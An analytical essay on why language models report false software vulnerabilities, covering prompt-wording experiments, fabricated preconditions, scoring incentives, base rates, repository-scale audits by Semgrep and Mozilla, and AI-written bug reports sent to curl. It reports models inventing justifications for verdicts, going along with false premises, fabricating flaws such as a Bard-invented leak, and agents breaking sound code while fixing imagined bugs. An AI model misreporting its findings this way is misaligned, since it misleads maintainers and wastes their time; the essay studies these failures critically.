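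GPT 5.2's explanations never mentioned duplicates. Its explanation under the neutral question was "Uses pointers to stable elements; logic safe". With the security engineer as the author, it became "Stores pointers to loop variable; potential dangling pointer". A dangling pointer is an address a program keeps after the data stored there is gone.

These two explanations contradict each other, and a simplified example in C++ shows how:

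```cpp
for (const AttrDef &def : attrs)   // def is the list element itself
    seen[def.name()] = &def;       // the address stays valid

for (AttrDef def : attrs)          // def is a temporary copy
    seen[def.name()] = &def;       // the address soon becomes invalid
```

The loops differ mainly in the `&` before `def` in their first lines. GPT 5.2's neutral explanation fits the upper loop, where the stored addresses remain usable as long as the list exists. Its later explanation fits the lower loop and describes a real type of bug, but Shahriar and colleagues confirmed that the function did not have it.

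They conclude that models reach a verdict from the context and then invent a justification for it. This is plausible because the models had to write the verdict before the explanation. A language model produces text in order, so the written explanation could not have influenced the verdict. But perhaps the mention of a security engineer first made GPT 5.2 mistakenly suspect a memory error, and that suspicion led to the verdict. Nine cases from one model are too few to tell which account is right.

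### Fabricated preconditions

A report can describe the code accurately and still be wrong about its security. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* (2026), the software maintainer defnull describes four reports of this kind that people had submitted:

- A web application could leak a system file if its public folder contained a link to that file.
- Attackers could insert headers into a web server's responses if a developer put untrusted input into the headers and the server software then failed to reject invalid characters.
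- Attackers could run their own code through signed cookies if the secret signing key leaked.
- An internal function could fail on invalid text, but the report showed no way to reach it with such text through the public interface.

Each report assumes that someone has already broken into the system or violated the rules for using the software, then presents the expected consequence as a new vulnerability.

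The patched `set_name` could attract such a report too. It limits `len` to 31, but it can't check that `src` really contains `len` bytes, because a pointer in C carries no information about size. Callers therefore have to pass the true length. This program doesn't:

```c
int main(void)
{
    struct user u;
    char *src = malloc(5);
    memcpy(src, "alice", 5);
    set_name(&u, src, 20);    /* src holds only 5 bytes */
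    free(src);
}
```

A memory checker will report that `set_name` reads past the end of `src`. The vulnerability report now has a working proof of concept, but it proves only that a caller can pass a false length, which is also true of `memcpy`. The over-read is a vulnerability only if a real caller passes a wrong length that an attacker can influence.

The fourth report on defnull's list had this problem. Its proof of concept called the internal function directly, bypassing the safeguards that normally surround it. A crash is good evidence only if the program that causes it uses the software as an attacker could.

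A report can be useful even if it depends on an unlikely precondition. defnull accepts that developers should fix a real bug if it makes another common bug much more harmful, though usually through a public bug report without a CVE number. By that standard, the report about cookies is harder to dismiss than the others. The software decoded the cookies with `cPickle`, a Python module that can run code while it decodes data. An attacker who steals a web application's signing key can usually forge its cookies, but here the attacker could also take over the server.

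In defnull's experience, fabricated preconditions are most common when someone explicitly asks a model to find vulnerabilities in software with no obvious ones. This fits the experiments on presupposing questions, but it is one maintainer's impression, and maintainers rarely see the prompt behind a report. The wording experiments can't confirm it, because they gave models only single functions or files.

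### Why these reports are convincing and slow to refute

A false report may be mostly true. The ImageMagick report cited a multiplication and types that are in the code, and a kind of overflow that occurs in other programs. It was wrong only about the order of two operations. A reader who confirms that the code exists and that such flaws are dangerous may not go on to check that order.

The security vendor XBOW argues in *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* that models learn from many accounts of real vulnerabilities and can produce an explanation that resembles them, but that this resemblance is only a reason to test the claim. XBOW has an interest in this argument because it sells a product that performs such tests, though the audit of 240 flags supports the argument.

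Another model can also miss an error in a fluent explanation. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that correctly flagged some code but based its explanation on an outdated comment. A second model graded the explanation and missed the mistake.

How long a refutation takes depends on the claim. Someone who knows C can reject the ImageMagick report in a minute, and a missed macro takes only a little longer, because the reader has to find its definition. Claims about what an attacker could do take much longer. Suppose a reporter claims that an attacker can make `set_name` read past the end of `src` but doesn't explain how. If ten functions call `set_name` and five others call each of those, a maintainer may have to examine 60 functions to rule it out. The reporter could have settled the question by naming one caller that passes a wrong length.

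## Why models lean toward reporting something

The wording of a question changes a model's verdict, and many models flag sound code under any wording. The experiments behind these findings don't show why. Perhaps models accept whatever a question presupposes. Perhaps their training rewarded guesses, or most of the security examples in it contained a flaw. Or perhaps a function on its own doesn't give a model enough information to confidently call it safe. Related research lends each explanation some support, but all four remain conjecture for vulnerability detection.

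### Going along with the premise

The most direct way to answer "Find the buffer overflow" is to describe one, whether or not it exists.

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) measured how often models challenge a false premise outside programming. The study phrased each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations.

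Six models that reason in writing before they answer failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. Those figures average over all five strengths of wording, including the neutral question, so they mix acceptance of a premise with factual error. With the strongest wording, the range was 37% to 70%. Stronger wording also made the models agree more with true claims, much as the violation-seeking wording increased flags on both vulnerable and patched functions.

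The researchers read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim. About 12% contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for writing that supported the claim. A request for a vulnerability report is similar, because a report also has to present evidence. Sathyanathan and colleagues believe the models treat agreement as what the user wants, but they did not test this.

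Most available work on false premises in programming is about writing code. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses GPT-4o to rewrite programming problems so that they rest on faulty premises. *Verification Trap* (2026) adds a false sentence to a programming task, such as a guarantee that the input is already sorted. A model may be right to rely on such a guarantee, since users can normally decide what input their program will receive. These results would only partly carry over to vulnerability detection, because users can't decide whether a finished function contains an overflow.

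Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested a situation closer to asking for a flaw that doesn't exist. A simulated user asked five models to refactor 60 Java programs (restructure the code without changing what it does) that were already in good shape, then kept asking for more over ten turns. Asking a model to "refactor further" implies that something is left to improve. The models left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns, and they resumed editing even after declaring the work complete.

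A model can apparently state that a request has no basis and then act on it anyway. But Jiang and colleagues designed their simulated user to be persistent, and a model could reasonably read a repeated request as a sign that the user is still dissatisfied. Someone who asks once for a vulnerability applies much less pressure.

Sycophancy may also be several behaviors. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreeing with a user's false claim from praising the user, and *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues that deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are not interchangeable. If so, a model that follows a scanner's "VULNERABLE" mark won't necessarily agree with a user who suspects a bug. Shahriar and colleagues left sycophancy out of their experiment because it requires a user to state a belief, so their results can't show that sycophancy causes the effect of wording.

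Accepting a premise could explain the extra flags that a presupposing question produces, but not over-reporting in response to a neutral question, which has no such premise. Even the extra flags are hard to attribute to the premise without a better control. *Verification Trap* includes a condition that adds a true but irrelevant sentence to measure the effect of adding any sentence, and the vulnerability experiments needed a similar one. Shahriar and colleagues found that Qwen, Claude and Gemini flagged more vulnerable functions on average when the prompt described the code's author, whether or not the description was flattering.

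### Scoring that rewards a guess

A student who doesn't know an answer should guess if the exam has no penalty for mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are in the same position, because developers optimize them for tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines mark each answer simply right or wrong.

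The same reasoning applies to a bug hunt. Suppose a grader awards 1 point for a true finding, deducts $\lambda$ points for a false one and gives 0 for "none". If a finding has probability $p$ of being true, reporting it earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

Reporting beats "none" when this is above zero:

$$p > \lambda(1-p) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of $\lambda = 0$, any finding that has any chance of being true is worth reporting. With $\lambda = 1$, the model should report a finding only if it is more than 50% sure, and with $\lambda = 9$, only if it is more than 90% sure. Kalai and colleagues instead choose the required confidence $t$ first and then set the penalty to $t/(1-t)$.

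If a model assigns a 5% probability to some caller of the patched `set_name` passing a false length, reporting an out-of-bounds read earns 0.05 points on average when wrong reports carry no penalty. The same report loses an average of 0.9 points at $\lambda = 1$ and 8.5 points at $\lambda = 9$.

However, answering "none", unlike answering "I don't know", is a claim that the code is sound, which a grader can mark right or wrong. If a correct "safe" also earns a point and mistakes lose no points, flagging has the higher expected score only when $p$ exceeds one half, so the scoring favors neither verdict. The incentive to guess therefore works best as an explanation for the lean toward reporting when graders count only the bugs that a model finds. Models also over-report on yes-or-no tasks, which suggests that either the habit carries over from open-ended searches or something else causes it.

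Some scores for yes-or-no tests favor flagging code as vulnerable. Recall and F1 give no credit for correctly identifying a function as safe. A developer who uses either score to choose between versions of a model could unintentionally select for over-reporting.

Human preferences may also push models toward reporting something. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and that reward models trained to imitate those ratings learn the same preference. A rater who can't check C code might well prefer a detailed vulnerability report to "I found nothing".

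No experiment described here connects this to vulnerability detection. Kalai and colleagues did not study it, and the researchers who measured false alarms tested finished models without controlling how developers had scored them in training.

### Examples that nearly always contain a flaw

Dahiya and colleagues state that models err toward "vulnerable" because security training data consists disproportionately of vulnerabilities. Published accounts usually describe the attack that worked and leave out the many attempts that failed, and examples of suspicious but harmless behavior are scarce. Security exercises are skewed the same way. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the organizers have planted a vulnerability for the player to find.

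Bayes' rule shows how such data could produce false alarms. Let $b$ be the share of vulnerable examples that a model has learned to expect. Let $L$ be the strength of the evidence in the code, meaning how many times more common that evidence is in vulnerable code than in sound code. Then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times L$$

Suppose a function has features that are four times as common in sound code as in vulnerable code, so that $L$ is 1/4. A model with a 90% prior that the function is vulnerable would still put the probability of a flaw at 69%. A model with a 50% prior would put it at 20%, and one with PrimeVul's 3% as its prior would put it below 1%. All three use the same evidence from the code, but only the first would report a flaw if the answer had to be yes or no.

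Dahiya and colleagues assert this explanation without testing it. Testing it would mean training copies of one model on different mixes of vulnerable and sound code, then comparing their false-positive rates. They instead compare their specialized model with commercial models that differ from it in many ways. The specialized model's developers also trained it to answer "benign" when uncertain, which would lower its false-positive rate whatever the mix of examples.

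The published rates fit that second cause. The specialized model is clearly more reluctant to flag code than Claude Sonnet 4.6, because its threshold $c$ is higher by about 0.77, far more than sampling error would explain. Its sensitivity $d'$ is also higher, by about 0.72, but that difference is borderline with only 150 functions, so the model may or may not be better at telling sound code from vulnerable code.

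Skewed public data probably can't fully explain why models lean toward reporting something. Developers train on much of the same public text, yet models asked the same neutral question had widely different false-positive rates. If training data is responsible, the differences presumably come from what each developer added later.

### A question the code can't answer

Whether the patched `set_name` is safe depends partly on its callers, which a model shown only the function can't see. A security reviewer could defend the answer "possibly vulnerable" by assuming the worst about callers, or "safe" by assuming that they follow the rules. The question "Is this code safe or vulnerable?" includes neither assumption.

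Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their theory. Their definition of an error doesn't cover answers that are wrong only because of something the question left out, such as an answer about cellphones when someone asks about phones and means landlines.

Models appear to respond to this uncertainty. Dahiya and colleagues complain that commercial models hedge with "potentially vulnerable" when asked for a plain verdict. If the only answers allowed are yes and no, a model that would have hedged must either flag the code or clear it, and a cautious reviewer would flag it.

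The user can supply the missing facts in the question. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which the user tells the model to assume that a string is not null and is properly terminated, then asks about one access to it. Asking the same model about the same function with and without such guarantees would show how many flags depend on missing context. Neither of the two wording experiments made this comparison.

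Missing context justifies only some false flags. It could justify a warning that `set_name` might read past the end of `src`, but not a report that the patched version overflows `name`, because the function itself prevents that overflow. It also doesn't explain Claude's mistake about ImageMagick, or why agents that could search the whole repository flagged many patched functions.

### Files with many bugs

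Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Single Bugs* that models often miss most of the flaws in files that contain many. We would expect the opposite if models simply tended to report flaws. The researchers used a language model to insert one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities, each from a different CWE class, into real source files. They then told five models to "Identify ALL vulnerabilities" and list the classes.

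The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 in two languages. The number found is recall multiplied by the number of inserted flaws.

| Flaws inserted | C, recall | C, found | Python, recall | Python, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 0.9 | 51% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 62% | 1.9 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 54% | 2.7 | 51% | 2.5 |
| 9 | 46% | 4.2 | 59% | 5.3 |

In C, the model found nearly every flaw that was alone in its file but fewer than half of the flaws in files with nine. It still found more flaws as the researchers added more, so it wasn't stopping at a fixed number. In Python, by contrast, it found the largest share of flaws in the files with nine.

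These figures call for caution. The researchers don't describe checking that the inserting model added all nine flaws, and any it failed to add would count as misses. Precision is at or near 100% in almost every test, which is hard to reconcile with the false alarms other researchers measured. The scoring may explain this. The published Python results for Mistral are also identical to its C results, apparently by mistake. The results don't include files without an inserted flaw, so they don't measure how often the models report something in sound code.

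If the undercount is real, it is evidence against the idea that training rewards every possible finding and ignores mistakes, because a model trained that way should produce long lists. Models could still tend to report something. When asked to "find the vulnerability", a model could report one or two plausible flaws and then stop, whether the file has none or many.

Models may also report too little in related tasks. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* cites a comparison in which GPT-4 and DeepSeek were fairly precise in detecting code smells but missed many.

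### A threshold with several possible causes

A reassuring sentence made some models miss most of the real vulnerabilities, and GPT 5.2 flagged less code when the code was marked "VULNERABLE". A threshold for reporting a vulnerability that shifts with the prompt could explain both results, provided that the same hint can shift it in different directions in different models. A fixed bias toward answering "vulnerable" can't explain the missed vulnerabilities. A tendency to agree with the prompt could, but it should also have made GPT 5.2 flag more of the marked code.

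A threshold only describes the behavior, though, and each of the four explanations could account for where it lies. Under the scoring rule, a report pays when the odds $p/(1-p)$ exceed $\lambda$. Combining this with Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence that a model should require before it reports a flaw:

$$L > \lambda \times \frac{1-b}{b}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and half of all code vulnerable, any evidence that favors a flaw is enough to justify reporting one. With $\lambda = 9$ and PrimeVul's base rate of 3%, the evidence should be about 290 times more common in vulnerable code than in sound code.

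Training on flawed examples would raise $b$, and so would accepting a user's claim that a bug exists. Scoring that ignores false alarms would lower $\lambda$. Missing context would keep $L$ close to 1, because the code the model can see isn't enough to show whether there is a bug. A reassuring prompt could lower $b$ with a statement that the code is sound, or raise $\lambda$ with a mention of the harm false alarms cause.

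Flag rates alone can't identify the cause, because doubling the odds $b/(1-b)$ has the same effect on verdicts as halving $\lambda$. A model that expects too many bugs therefore looks the same as one that gives little weight to false alarms.

A shift in the model's threshold for reporting a bug doesn't obviously explain every change in its answers. When Shahriar and colleagues changed the stated author of the code from a junior developer to a principal security engineer, Claude stopped flagging 12 vulnerable functions and started flagging 15 others. A single threshold moving in one direction would produce only one of these two kinds of change. The other kind may be ordinary variation between runs, or the description of the author may have changed how the model read particular functions.

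To separate the causes, researchers would need to control training. They could train copies of one model on data with different proportions of vulnerable code while scoring them all the same way, then keep the proportion fixed and vary the penalty for false findings. If the copies still flagged more code when a user claimed that it had a bug, the researchers could measure how much of the tendency to report bugs comes from the claim.

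## How false positives multiply when a whole repository is searched

Nearly all the functions in a real repository are free of vulnerabilities, so a model has far more chances to make a false report than a true one. A false-positive rate that looks tolerable in a test on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions can therefore produce so many false reports that the real ones are hard to find.

### A thousand functions, five of them vulnerable

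By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a function is vulnerable by $r/f$, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. If vulnerabilities are rare and false flags are common, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so with a base rate of $b$ precision is roughly

$$b \times \frac{r}{f}$$

Suppose that a project has 1,000 functions, that five of them are vulnerable, and that someone asks DeepSeek V3.1 about each one separately. The rates that Shahriar and colleagues measured for that model would give these results:

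| | Neutral question | Violation-seeking wording |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 5 × 0.326 = 1.6 | 5 × 0.649 = 3.2 |
| False flags | 995 × 0.279 = 278 | 995 × 0.643 = 640 |
| Precision | 0.58% | 0.50% |
| Flags to read per real vulnerability | 171 | 198 |

Someone who ignored the model and read the functions in random order would find one vulnerability in every 200 functions, so the flags save almost no work. At 15 minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 70 hours for the neutral question's list and about 160 for the other list. The longer list contains 1.6 more real vulnerabilities, and the reviewer would have to check roughly 225 extra flags to find each one.

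For half of the flags to be correct, the model can't make more false flags than true ones. At DeepSeek's neutral recall, that allows only one or two false flags among the 995 sound functions, a false-positive rate of about 0.16%.

This example illustrates the arithmetic but isn't a forecast for a real audit, because its false-positive rates come from patched functions, which look almost exactly like vulnerable ones. Ordinary code includes many functions with nothing suspicious in them, such as those that only return a stored number, and models probably flag these less often. But even if the rate on ordinary code were a tenth of DeepSeek's neutral rate, the list would have 28 false flags and 1.6 true ones, a precision of 5.5%.

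### Running the same search again

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so users often run a search more than once. They can pool the findings from all the runs or keep only those that recur.

Assume that the runs are independent, so that a flag on a function in one run doesn't make a flag on that function in the next run any more or less likely. After $k$ runs, pooling gives

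$$r_{\text{pooled}} = 1-(1-r)^k, \qquad f_{\text{pooled}} = 1-(1-f)^k$$

and keeping only the functions that the model flagged every time gives $r^k$ and $f^k$. Take an invented model that is much better than DeepSeek, with 50% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and the same 1,000 functions:

| Findings kept | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a single run | 2.5 | 19.9 | 11% |
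| From any of three runs | 4.4 | 58.5 | 7% |
| From at least two of three runs | 2.5 | 1.2 | 68% |
| From all three runs | 0.6 | 0.01 | 99% |

Pooling the flags from three runs finds most of the vulnerabilities but nearly triples the false flags. Requiring at least two of the three runs to agree on a flag looks worthwhile, since it removes almost all the false flags and keeps as many true flags as a single run produces.

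This trade-off depends on the independence assumption, which is unlikely to hold. A model that doesn't recognize a project's bounds-checking macro will probably miss it again on the next run. If half of the 20 false flags come from such mistakes and recur every time, the two-out-of-three rule leaves about 10 false flags and a precision of 20%. Requiring all three runs to agree lowers precision to 6%, which is worse than a single run, because real bugs that the model finds only half the time are usually dropped while the recurring mistakes remain.

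Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) describes three identical searches of one web application that produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, with only partial overlap. When the researchers kept repeating a prompt, the agent eventually repeated earlier findings. This is better than the independence formula predicts, because under that formula false flags accumulate until every sound function has been flagged. Semgrep didn't publish how many findings in each run were real, so the test can't show whether recurring findings are more likely to be real.

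Semgrep suspects that results vary between runs because an agent has to summarize a large project as it reads, and loses details such as function names and file paths. This variation causes problems for teams that track findings automatically. Their systems often mark a finding as fixed when it disappears, so a real vulnerability that one run misses may be closed, then filed as new when a later run finds it.

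### Eleven web applications

In the main part of the test, Semgrep ran two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini, on 11 open-source Python web applications. The applications totaled more than 800,000 lines of code, and the agents could read each project in full. Semgrep's staff then reviewed all 445 findings by hand and tested most of them on the running applications.

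Claude Code reported 330 vulnerabilities, of which 46 (14%) were real. Codex reported 115, of which 21 (18%) were real. Semgrep calls the remaining 86% and 82% "false positive rates", but they are percentages of the reported vulnerabilities, not of the sound code. This measure is usually called the false-discovery rate, and it equals one minus precision.

Accuracy varied by type of flaw. Only two of Claude Code's 38 reports of SQL injection were correct, and Codex's 28 reports of cross-site scripting were all wrong. Claude Code did best on insecure direct object references, where a user can see someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request. It was right in 13 of 59 reports (22%), but 10 of the 13 came from one application, where every report of this flaw was correct. In the other ten applications, it was right in 3 of 49 reports.

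Semgrep's prompt told the agents that someone had reported "several" vulnerabilities of a named type in the application and asked them to find every one. Each agent received this claim 66 times, once for each of six types in each application. Claude Code reported an average of five findings per search, of which fewer than one was real. Semgrep didn't test a neutral prompt, so nobody can tell how many of the false findings came from the wording.

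A different prompt produced far fewer findings. Claude Code has a built-in security review command, which Anthropic designed for checking proposed changes. When Semgrep ran it on three of the applications in full, the command reported one problem in total. It missed all ten of the real object-reference flaws in one of those applications.

Some of the false findings were harmless, such as advice to rewrite an already safe database query in a safer form. Others led to damage because the prompt also told the agents to fix what they found. In several cases, the agent broke sound JavaScript by escaping text that the program had already escaped.

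Claude Code's searches cost $114 in total. Checking the results at 15 minutes per finding would take a person more than 80 hours. Both models are now old, and Semgrep has an interest in the outcome because it sells a code scanner and argues that agents work best in combination with such tools.

### Twenty-four open-source projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* covers newer models. It compares two general agents, five specialized detectors built on language models, and four traditional static analyzers, which check code against fixed rules. The tests covered 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including several parts of the Linux kernel. The table gives the results for five of the tools. RepoAudit uses a language model to follow paths through the code, and IRIS uses one to tell the traditional analyzer CodeQL which functions matter for security.

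| Tool | Warnings, C/C++ | False, C/C++ | Warnings, Java | False, Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 22 | 9% | 22 | 32% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 54 | 74% | 77 | 82% |
| RepoAudit (GPT-5.4) | 453 | 95% | – | – |
| IRIS (GPT-5.4) | – | – | 268 | 79% |
| CodeQL | 6,774 | 86% | 100 | 77% |

The two agents raised far fewer flags than there were in the example with 1,000 functions. For example, Codex reported three flaws in Linux's network drivers, which have 3.9 million lines of code, and the study counts all three as real. An agent that searches a project decides which parts to examine and what to report, whereas DeepSeek had to give a verdict on every function. DeepSeek's false-positive rate per function is therefore not a sound basis for predicting how many false reports an agent will make.

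Codex also labeled the warnings as true or false, including its own, which is a weakness. The researchers limited this problem by checking 621 labels by hand, and 94% were correct. They checked up to five "true" and five "false" labels for each tool and project, which covers all 44 of Codex's own warnings because it reported so few.

By these labels, 35 of Codex's 44 warnings were real, compared with 28 of Claude Code's 131. In a separate test on 265 known vulnerabilities, Claude Code found more than Codex, 192 against 165, by issuing many more warnings, 626 against 355. The models may have seen some of those known flaws in training, so the newer projects are a better guide to how the agents handle unfamiliar code.

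The researchers suggest that Codex was more accurate because it investigated each warning more thoroughly, making 32 tool calls per reported flaw compared with Claude Code's 21. This ratio is weak evidence of thoroughness. Claude Code made almost twice as many tool calls in total, and its ratio is lower only because it reported three times as many flaws. An agent can raise its ratio by leaving out doubtful findings, without doing any more checking.

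Claude Code cost less than Codex per warning ($1.77 against $2.93) but more per real finding (about $8.30 against $3.70). These figures leave out the time people spend on false warnings.

### One mistake, many warnings

The study also sorted 5,896 false warnings by cause. In 63% of them, the tool had mistaken a harmless operation for one that matters to security, for example by treating an ordinary variable as newly allocated memory. Another 15% arose because the tool followed the code through too few functions.

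The 63% probably overstates how common that mistake is among language models. IRIS with the older model GPT-4 produced almost half of those cases. The researchers also assigned each warning only one cause and considered this one first, so the 63% includes warnings that had other causes too. Claude Code's 103 false warnings had more varied causes. Misjudged operations accounted for 42%, while too little context, overlooked protections and impossible paths through the code each accounted for 15% to 19%.

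Some mistakes can happen only when a tool sees a whole repository. The text editor Vim has two versions of a function that removes a scrollbar, one for Windows and one for the operating system Haiku, and each build of Vim contains only one of them. A model found two calls to this function in a row and matched one to the Haiku version and the other to the Windows version. It then analyzed a sequence of events that cannot happen in any build of Vim.

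A tool can also repeat a single mistake thousands of times in a large project. CodeQL issued 6,345 warnings about possible null pointers in the multimedia software GPAC. In 4,827 of them, the function that supplied the pointer guaranteed that it would never be null, so the calling code didn't need to check. CodeQL applies fixed rules, but a language model that misses such a guarantee could make the same mistake wherever the project relies on it. Because these false reports share a cause, a maintainer who understands one can dismiss them all, provided that the tool groups them.

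### The search of Firefox

Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks in early 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran the search. After 20 minutes, Claude reported that the browser's JavaScript engine could keep using memory after releasing it. A researcher reproduced the bug on a separate machine with the latest version of Firefox, and two colleagues confirmed it before they filed a report with a proposed fix.

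By then Claude had produced 50 more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, asked Anthropic to submit everything in bulk, even crashes that might have no security implications. Anthropic eventually scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files and submitted 112 reports.

Mozilla reports in *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* that it issued 22 CVE numbers and rated 14 of the bugs as high severity. The other 90 reports described bugs that were not security-sensitive, many of them failed assertions. Mozilla has fixed most of these 90 bugs as well.

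Only 20% of the reports described a vulnerability, about the same share as in Codex's findings in the Semgrep test. But the other 80% were real defects that Mozilla had asked to see, and Anthropic had not claimed they were all vulnerabilities. The reports included minimal test cases (short inputs that trigger the bug), which let Mozilla's engineers confirm each problem quickly.

Neither company's account gives the number of suspected bugs that Claude failed to reproduce, so Claude's first suspicions may have been no more accurate than those in the controlled experiments. The slightly older Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 88% of patched files when it could only read them. At that rate, it would have flagged about 5,300 of the 6,000 Firefox files. Most Firefox files are probably less suspicious than files with a recent security fix, but even a much lower rate would produce far more than 112 flags.

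### Mozilla's own searches

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), its engineers had previously used GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read high-risk code without running it, but this produced too many false positives to do on a large scale. After the reports from Anthropic, they built a system in which each agent searches one file, then writes and runs test cases to check suspected bugs. Other parts of the system remove duplicates and pass the results to the engineers responsible for the code.

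This system, using the newer model Claude Mythos Preview, found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. These counts include only fixed bugs, so they don't show how many candidates the system or the engineers rejected.

Whether a test case demonstrates a real bug depends on what it is allowed to assume. Some of Mozilla's agents look for ways out of the sandbox, a restricted process in which Firefox handles web pages. To test an escape, an agent may alter Firefox's own source code, as long as the altered code runs only inside the sandbox. This assumes that an attacker has already taken over part of the browser, which would look like a fabricated precondition in other contexts but is legitimate here because the sandbox exists to contain such an attacker. Mozilla's reward program for outside researchers has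 similar rules.

### Why some searches succeed

Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview, has also used it to scan thousands of open-source projects. According to the company's figures, quoted in the Hacker News thread *Project Glasswing*, the model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real, but agreed that the severity was high or critical for only 1,094. The assessments didn't cover the nearly 17,000 findings that the model rated less serious.

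The table shows what share of the reports in each search described a real vulnerability.

| Search | Reports assessed | Real vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 web applications, Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 330 | 46 | 14% |
| 11 web applications, Codex (o4-mini) | 115 | 21 | 18% |
| 24 projects, Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 131 | 28 | 21% |
| 24 projects, Codex (GPT-5.4) | 44 | 35 | 80% |
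| Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 | 112 | 22 | 20% |
| Open-source scan, Mythos Preview, high or critical only | 1,752 | 1,587 | 91% |

Both good and poor searches have used prompts that presuppose a bug. Mozilla describes the core of its prompt as "there is a bug in this part of the code, please find it", followed by a request to build a test case. This presupposes a bug as firmly as Semgrep's prompt did, but Mozilla's agents had to trigger the bug, while Semgrep's only had to explain why it was real.

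A presupposing question does less harm when such a test follows it, as the example with 1,000 functions shows. Suppose a test confirms half of the real vulnerabilities and wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the false ones. The neutral question would then yield 0.8 true findings and 0.3 false ones, while the violation-seeking question would yield 1.6 true and 0.6 false. Precision is over 70% either way, but the violation-seeking question doubles the real findings, and its additional false flags mostly waste computer time rather than a maintainer's time.

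Better models probably matter too. Mozilla credits its improved results to both more capable models and better techniques, and no published comparison separates the two. Codex's 80% suggests that an agent can limit false reports by being selective. However, the researchers judged its warnings by inspecting the code, which is weaker evidence than a crash.

Firefox is also an unusually good target for this method, because many of its bugs are memory errors, which a memory checker can detect automatically, and Mozilla already had the equipment to run huge numbers of tests. But a web application doesn't crash when it shows one customer another customer's invoice. A test for that flaw needs rules for who is allowed to see which invoice, and the code may not contain them. Semgrep found that many of Claude Code's reports of this kind looked correct at first, and its staff had to try most of them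 on the running application to be certain.

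## What open-source maintainers received

People who maintain open-source software have to read every vulnerability report they receive, because any one could describe a real danger to users. Many do this in their spare time. The best-documented case is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that about thirty billion copies exist. He has written about AI-generated reports since January 2024, mostly on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. Over that time, the typical report has gone from describing an invented bug to describing a real one, but the maintainers have more work than ever.

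### The first reports written with AI

In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. The reports came through HackerOne, a website that runs such programs for many organizations. By January 2024 the project had received 415 reports, Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. The security team had confirmed 64 (15%) as vulnerabilities and marked 77 (19%) as "informative", which usually meant ordinary bugs. The other 274 (66%) were neither.

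Most reports were worthless even before AI played much part in them. According to Stenberg, some people had always searched the source code for suspicious patterns, or run a basic scanner, and sent in the results unchecked in the hope of a reward. The team could usually dismiss these reports quickly. He worried about AI because it made worthless reports look competent, so they took longer to refute.

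His first example dates from the fall of 2023, when he had announced that curl would soon publish details of a serious vulnerability, CVE-2023-38545. The day before publication, shelldoit (2023) reported that the code changes for the fix were already on the internet. The user had "searched in the Bard" (Google's chatbot at the time) about the vulnerability and received a description of the flaw and the fix. Nothing had leaked. Bard had made up the answer by combining details of older flaws. The team closed the report quickly because the user had named the tool.

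### A buffer overflow that could not happen

The second example took longer. On December 28, 2023, a user called hackers_ submitted *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*. A WebSocket is a connection that lets a program and a server send each other messages at any time. To open one, curl sends the server a nonce, a random value used only once. The sender claimed that curl copied this nonce with `strcpy`, which could overflow a buffer if nothing checked the length. The steps to reproduce the problem included supplying a nonce too long for the buffer.

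In simplified form, the code looked like this:

```c
unsigned char rand[16];      /* random bytes that curl generates */
char keyval[40];
...
/* randstr holds the bytes as base64 text, randlen its length */
if (randlen >= sizeof(keyval))
    return CURLE_FAILED_INIT;
strcpy(keyval, randstr);
```

curl checks the length of the encoded nonce just before copying it into a 40-character array. The copy would be safe even without that check, because Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so the 16-byte nonce becomes 24 characters, or 25 with the final zero. Nobody can supply a longer nonce, because curl generates the value itself. Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2024) points out that this code has solid length checks. The mistake matches two common causes in the audit of 240 flags, a function with a bad reputation and a check that the model overlooked.

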